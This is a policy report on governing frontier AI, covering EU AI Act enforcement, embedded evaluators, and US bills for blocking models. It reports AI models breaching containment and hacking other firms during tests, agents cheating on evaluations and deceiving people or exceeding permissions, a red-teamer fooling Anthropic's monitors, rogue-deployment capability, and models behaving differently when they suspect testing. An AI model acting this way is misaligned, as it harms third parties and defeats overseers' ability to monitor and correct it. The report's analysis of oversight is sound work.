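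The rule for companies that modify someone else's model has a similar problem. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Extra training on the scale of R1's, at 5% of the original compute, would fall far below the threshold even if it greatly changed what the model could do.

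### Where experts split on thresholds

Researchers at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD surveyed experts on these questions in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and rated 98 statements. The researchers also ran a public consultation.

The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play. Supporters considered them easy to measure and easy for outsiders to verify. Critics thought that companies could game them and that they would quickly become ineffective. The experts also did not agree on how to justify a particular number or how many tiers to have, and some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all.

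However, the experts widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. They preferred several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. The AI Act is broadly consistent with this, because crossing 10^25 operations triggers extra duties rather than a ban.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether governments should use thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly, and they acknowledge their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Only 116 people finished the survey. It also closed three months before DeepSeek released R1, so some participants might now give compute less weight.

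### What the rules cost

The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mainly covered AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later and agreed on them in December 2023. The assessment therefore could not include estimates of the cost of testing a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, or of how much risk the tests would remove.

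The Commission's cost figures are for much smaller products. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The same percentages would give roughly €26 million to €43 million for a model that cost €500 million to train, but nothing suggests that testing costs grow in proportion to training costs.

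The Commission had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable, and its critics had interests of their own. In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, objected that the calculation misused figures from a study they had helped write. The study's overhead estimate applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no existing safeguards. The Commission had paid for the study, so the researchers were not neutral either, but their objection is valid regardless. Neither side's figures measure the cost of frontier developers' current duties.

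A break-even calculation can at least show how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose ten companies each spent a hypothetical €30 million a year on the systemic-risk duties, and a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion. The rules would then break even if they lowered the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. That would be a 3% reduction in the risk if the baseline is 1% a year, and a 30% reduction if it is 0.1%.

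### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

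In October, the focus moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the requests covered every containment breach by the models, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

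On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine, although some headlines since October have described the requests as investigations.

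Some critics want it to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the point about compute is sound, as the outsider's estimate showed.

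Trade politics could slow enforcement further. The Next Web reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A company that expects the Commission to avoid another such dispute has less reason to fear a 3% fine.

### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on two exemptions in the Act. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 25 of the preamble makes clear that the second exemption includes work on future products. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing.

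The Commission's best argument is that the duty to mitigate systemic risks explicitly covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Code also applies risk assessment before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This argument is stronger for models that are sold in the EU. If a company later sells a model there, the duty can plausibly cover its earlier development. If the model is already on sale, the exemption for testing before release no longer applies. But the Act covers general-purpose models when a company places them on the EU market, and OpenAI said it never meant to release the more capable of its models, so that model may never have been on the market.

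Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Commission might also invoke. In the Act, this phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a simulated environment reaches the real world by accident, and a court could decide either way whether the exception covers that case.

Pistillo argues for a middle position, in which the Act covers models that a company uses internally, such as for writing software or office work, unless it built and uses them solely for scientific research. Research and testing before that internal use would arguably remain outside the Act. He calls the question open. He works for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and could gain work from a broad interpretation. Location is also a problem, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the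 Union", and much of American companies' internal use takes place elsewhere.

The breadth of the exemption matters a great deal for loss of control. If half of that risk arose inside companies before release, a broad exemption would halve the Act's maximum effect on it, however well companies complied after release. California avoided the ambiguity by explicitly mentioning internal use in its law.

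### Whether companies have changed their behaviour

The most convincing evidence would be a decision that a company would otherwise have made differently. Internal records might show that it postponed a release because its assessment under the Code found an unacceptable risk. Researchers could also compare Meta, which did not sign the Code, with companies that did, looking at the quality of their tests and the speed of their incident reports before and after August 2026. The comparison would be rough because Meta would be the only company in the control group and must also obey the Act. California's law or the summer's hacking incidents could also explain an improvement that appears to come from the EU's rules.

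The evidence so far mostly concerns paperwork and cooperation. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. This suggests that the reporting duty had some effect, although officials would have learned of the hack anyway because OpenAI also disclosed it publicly. Many companies have complied poorly with the simpler duty to summarise training data, publishing only cursory information or none.

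Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) quotes a consultant who says transparency notices required by the Act have already spread. These notices identify AI-generated material but don't indicate whether a model is dangerous. The consultant's firm advises companies, so it benefits when they take the rules seriously.

None of this shows that the Act has made a frontier model safer. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic may be more informative, because the Commission asked the companies what they had changed in their risk assessments and security. But even a detailed list of improvements wouldn't show whether the companies made them because of the law or because their models had just attacked other businesses.

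## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

In the United States and Britain, outsiders test frontier models only if the developer agrees. Two government institutes and a few independent evaluators do the testing, and some of the independent evaluators now work in the companies' offices. The developer usually decides what they may examine and has a say in how much of the evidence they publish. The European Commission can now require a developer to let it examine a model.

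### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The testing began under the Biden administration.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The institute did test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so cooperation had not ended. But because the institute needs developers' permission, it cannot count on testing the models that concern it most.

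President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another route to government testing for models with strong hacking skills. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

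Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes this as a review before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Taft adds that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked that draft, and PBS quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

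The order rules out mandatory licensing, and its tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. It also does not require anyone to publish the findings. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the developer's access terms can include nondisclosure requirements.

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, such as who sees a result and what happens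 next.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also introduced a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since METR is there by invitation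 and bank examiners act for a regulator with legal powers.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms at both companies. The terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI come partly from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the rest come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

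| Evaluator | What it examines | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
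| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Approves staff and access, can request redactions, and bars publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to find problems in training | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay; its own researchers are the main audience |

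Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can publish which access requests OpenAI turned down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards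 yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem than the missing messages. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was internal-only. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it found the same behaviour there, it could tell only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, and not the public.

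Anthropic's redactions have already limited what an independent evaluator could publish. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead. Showing the full evidence to a government body would let someone outside the company check the reasoning without giving the evidence to competitors.

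### From a test result to a claim about risk

To assess risk, an evaluator has to choose tasks that resemble the danger, draw out the model's full ability, compare the result with what people can do, and infer how much real-world harm could follow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a good example because METR had unusually broad access and described many of the difficulties itself.

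METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

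Agents did best on work that is easy to check. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks. A rogue deployment also requires stealth, strategy and the ability to anticipate opponents, and METR found the agents much weaker at these. Programming tests alone would therefore have overstated the danger. METR added eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack its own infrastructure, but eight is a small number for judging such varied skills.

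A model may fail a test because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too few attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, an evaluator who tries once will probably record a failure. Someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Scores can also be too high. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Cheating makes a run weaker evidence of skill, but it is evidence of a willingness to break rules, and METR counted it as such.

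A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned in private, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. The best models at the time needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for them. That conclusion is less reassuring now that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

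METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments depends on somebody investigating. It would have offered little reassurance in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had seen warning signs but had not understood them.

Anthropic's own risk report of February 2026 had a problem at the same step. It relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised the overall argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage.

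### How long and how far to trust a result

Test results go out of date quickly. METR collected evidence for the risk report between 16 February and 16 March and published the report in May, when it already expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A benchmark can also stop being useful once models solve nearly every task, because their scores no longer show which model is more dangerous. Models reached expert level on the virology troubleshooting test years earlier than most forecasters expected.

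Written tests can also measure knowledge without predicting practical success, as the Active Site trial showed. But evaluators cannot discount every written test by the same amount. The gap between test results and practical success may be much smaller for cyberattacks, because the test and the real task can both take place entirely on a computer.

Another problem for tests of behaviour is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one alignment test by the UK institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's joint work with OpenAI as having demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, although a model that considers it might be in a test does not necessarily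 behave differently.

The possible error is large. If q is the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, then:

observed misbehaviour = q × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − q) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the evaluator observes misbehaviour in 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of them. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, it misbehaves 5% of the time there, which is 25 times the observed rate. The 5% is invented, and the UK result doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or whether suspicion changed its behaviour at all. But the result does mean a low rate of misbehaviour in that test is poor evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

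METR responded by giving little weight to artificial tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave. It relied more on incidents from real use, some of which companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own capability tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This kind of evidence is less affected by evaluation awareness, but it depends on companies noticing incidents and sharing them, which they did slowly in the summer of 2026.

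### Whether testing has changed a release

In the documented cases, testing changed the conditions under which developers released their models, but the developers themselves set the thresholds and chose the responses. For example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 after biological tests.

Releases that an outside evaluator stopped are much harder to find. METR lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its work in the spring of 2026 but does not mention any effect on the release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements about embedded evaluators also do not describe a model that either company withheld because of an outsider's finding.

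The absence of a cancelled release may understate the influence of outside evaluators. A developer that receives a bad result can fix the fault quietly and release the model on schedule, and confidentiality terms can keep the exchange secret. It is also possible that no model has yet been dangerous enough to cancel. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could record its planned release date and safeguards before the evaluation, then publish what it changed and why. The record could omit dangerous details.

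### Objections to relying on evaluators

Evaluators may go easy on the companies they depend on. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence exclude evaluators with equity in the company, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying another evaluator, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

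Refusing payment from developers only partly frees an evaluator from depending on them, because even a well-funded evaluator cannot do its job if a company denies it access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the roughly six months to August 2026, but it also receives model access and free usage from developers.

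METR's record is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can criticise a company publicly and keep its access. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In its November assessment, METR disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed. This is encouraging, but it involves only one evaluator and one company, at a time when both gained from appearing open. A finding that would prevent a major product launch would be a harder test.

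A clean result could also make people careless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous models while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 4.5%. If the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%. The announcement could sound the same in both cases, and a company that relaxed its safeguards because of the weaker test could easily increase the risk.

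Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the July timeline supports the argument. Regular assessments of a whole company, like METR's, would cover more of the risk than a single test before release. Transluce, which also benefits from the new arrangements, cautions that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight.

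Inside access could be expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which is at least $400 million a year together. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, spending $400 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. That is 4% of the risk if the probability would otherwise be 1% a year, and 40% if it would be 0.1%. Evaluations that only confirm what a company already knows would not reduce the risk this much, so most of the value depends on finding dangers the company has missed and getting it to act on them.

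There is also no common standard for when a model fails an evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but AEF-1 covers the terms of an evaluation, not how much danger from a model is acceptable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would at least let a second evaluator check whether the first had been too lenient.

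Defenders of the current pilots can reasonably argue that a pass mark set today might be obsolete within months, and that evaluators need experience before they can write a good one. Developers could still commit in advance to a response for each serious finding, and revise those commitments as tests improve. Under the June order, a model that crosses the NSA's threshold receives a label, and its developer is invited to share it early but remains free to release it whatever the tests find.

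## Proposals to let the US government block a model

Several bills would let a federal official suspend a model, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Most would also override some state laws, which has drawn much of the opposition.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

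Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing an agency to approve their models in advance. But the state attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a judge to order a developer to stop.

More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, warning that the most powerful models might soon expand access to biological weapons and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected it to stifle open-source development. After legislators adopted some of its suggested changes, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

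Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Because the bill was vetoed, its opponents' predictions were never tested. The supporters' warning about hacking has looked stronger since the summer of 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems during tests, although those attacks did not cause damage on the scale the bill addressed. The Active Site trial gives less support to the warning about biological weapons.

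Later events have supported Newsom's point about size. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that only months after the veto, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. They conclude that the $100 million limit would have been more or less obsolete by then, and that an agency should set such definitions because it can update them faster than a legislature can. Lowering the cost limit alone would not have brought that model under the bill, because its training also used only about a thirtieth of the compute the bill set as its threshold.

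### The federal proposals of 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would create licensed private organisations to audit developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. None of the draft's section headings mentions emergency orders.

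Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release.

Another bipartisan bill from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, revives SB 1047's shutdown requirement. It would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

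Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

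In June, OpenAI proposed a weaker role for government. Under its blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Finding required | Effect on state law |
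|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Penalties of up to $1 million a day | Breach of the safety requirements | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Test the model and recommend changes | None, since it could not block | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
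| Senate draft (September) | Block a release | Model judged unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |

The table gives the FRONTIER Act's terms as introduced. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, and an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, came out the same day.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the testing requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time. If the agency were understaffed, models would get through by default. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic published a competing proposal, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Two leading developers therefore disagree publicly about whether the government should have this power.

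### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act describes a blocking power in the most detail. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request.

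A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of business before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. Judges could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, they often defer to agencies on technical questions.

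The bill requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines loosely as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of a catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's and New York's. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the bill sets no minimum probability. Under a literal reading, a risk that already exists would qualify even if the disaster were years away, though a court might interpret "imminent" more narrowly.

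The Secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits, although the bill's private verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire one of these licensed verifiers, which would report at least every six months. If a verifier found that a model failed this standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary.

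An important strength of the bill is that it covers internal use. A power limited to releases could not have stopped the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The bill also makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have required a report of the attack, which the state laws may not require. But the Secretary can act only on what officials know, and even OpenAI was slow to connect the attack to its models.

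### When blocking is worth the cost

Any regulator with the power to block models will make mistakes, because tests can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. Suppose 5 of 100 models under review are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If the regulator blocks every flagged model, on average it will miss 1 dangerous model and block 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about 70% of the blocked models will be safe.

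That may still be a good policy. Let H be the expected harm that blocking one dangerous model prevents, minus the benefits that model would have brought, and let C be the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is worthwhile if:

4 × H > 9.5 × C

Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the expected harm from a dangerous model (H) is more than about 2.4 times the cost of blocking a safe one (C). If blocking a safe model costs $1 billion in lost services, H must be more than about $2.4 billion. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, that means each dangerous model must have more than about a 0.24% chance of causing it. At a 1% chance, blocking prevents $40 billion in expected harm in total and costs $9.5 billion. At 0.1%, it prevents only $4 billion, which is less than it costs.

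The result depends heavily on the quality of the test and on how many models are dangerous. The table changes one feature of the example at a time and keeps the $1 billion and $1 trillion figures fixed. Blocking is better than never blocking when the chance of catastrophe per dangerous model is above the figure in the last column.

| Situation | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Break-even chance |
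|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9.5 | 0.24% |
| Only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 0.8 | 9.9 | 1.24% |
| Second independent test of flagged models | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.03% |
| Better test: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.04% |

A second test removes most of the mistaken blocks but lets through another 0.8 dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's hearing could serve as a second test if the hearing officer examines new evidence. If the officer only rereads the original test results, the two decisions will share errors and the benefit will be much smaller.

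H also depends on how much of the harm would happen despite the block. If an equally capable model from another company would cause half of it anyway, H is halved and the break-even chance in the original example doubles to about 0.48%. C depends on how long the block lasts. A developer that can fix the problem in two weeks loses far less than one whose model stays suspended through several renewals.

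### What happens to state law

For three years, the June draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the wording could pre-empt all three states' laws.

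Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than no bill because of its broad pre-emption. Supporters of a single standard reply that frontier models cross state lines and that conflicting rules would burden developers. Winter and Bullock accept this in principle but describe the burden from conflicting rules as "almost purely hypothetical" so far.

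The FRONTIER Act is narrower, pre-empting state duties on developers in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protection seems to survive, which matters because the bill has no whistleblower section. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, also seems to fall outside the three areas unless it depends on outside certification or approval. But the bill sets no end date for pre-emption, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years.

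A more immediate risk is that Congress could remove state laws before the federal replacement works. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's blueprint could have this effect, and the FRONTIER Act could too. The Act's pre-emption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. Officials would have 180 days to set up incident reporting.

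The size of this gap would depend partly on how courts interpret the word "new". The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. If a court decided that duties already in force are not new, developers would have to follow both state and federal rules. If it decided that they are new, California's reporting rules would stop months before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

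### Innovation, government power and China

Opponents of strict regulation often point to nuclear energy. As Winter and Bullock summarise the argument, heavy rules made nuclear power uncompetitive, and air pollution from other fuels killed people who might otherwise have lived. Critics also blame regulation for Europe's weaker technology industry. The nuclear example shows that excessive caution can cost lives, but it concerns permanent rules for a whole industry. An emergency power that officials rarely used might have little effect on innovation. The European comparison is weaker evidence, because Europe and the United States differ in many other ways.

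Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the FRONTIER Act's sponsors as saying that the bill targets only a handful of companies. This is true of its heaviest routine duties, which apply only to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But emergency orders could apply to any developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. A start-up with a single product would be much less able than Google to survive a 90-day suspension.

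There is more direct evidence for the argument about government power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos on 12 June, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In its view, the administration's actions together amount to licensing in practice. Winter and Bullock cite a separate dispute in which they say the Department of War appeared to misuse emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency.

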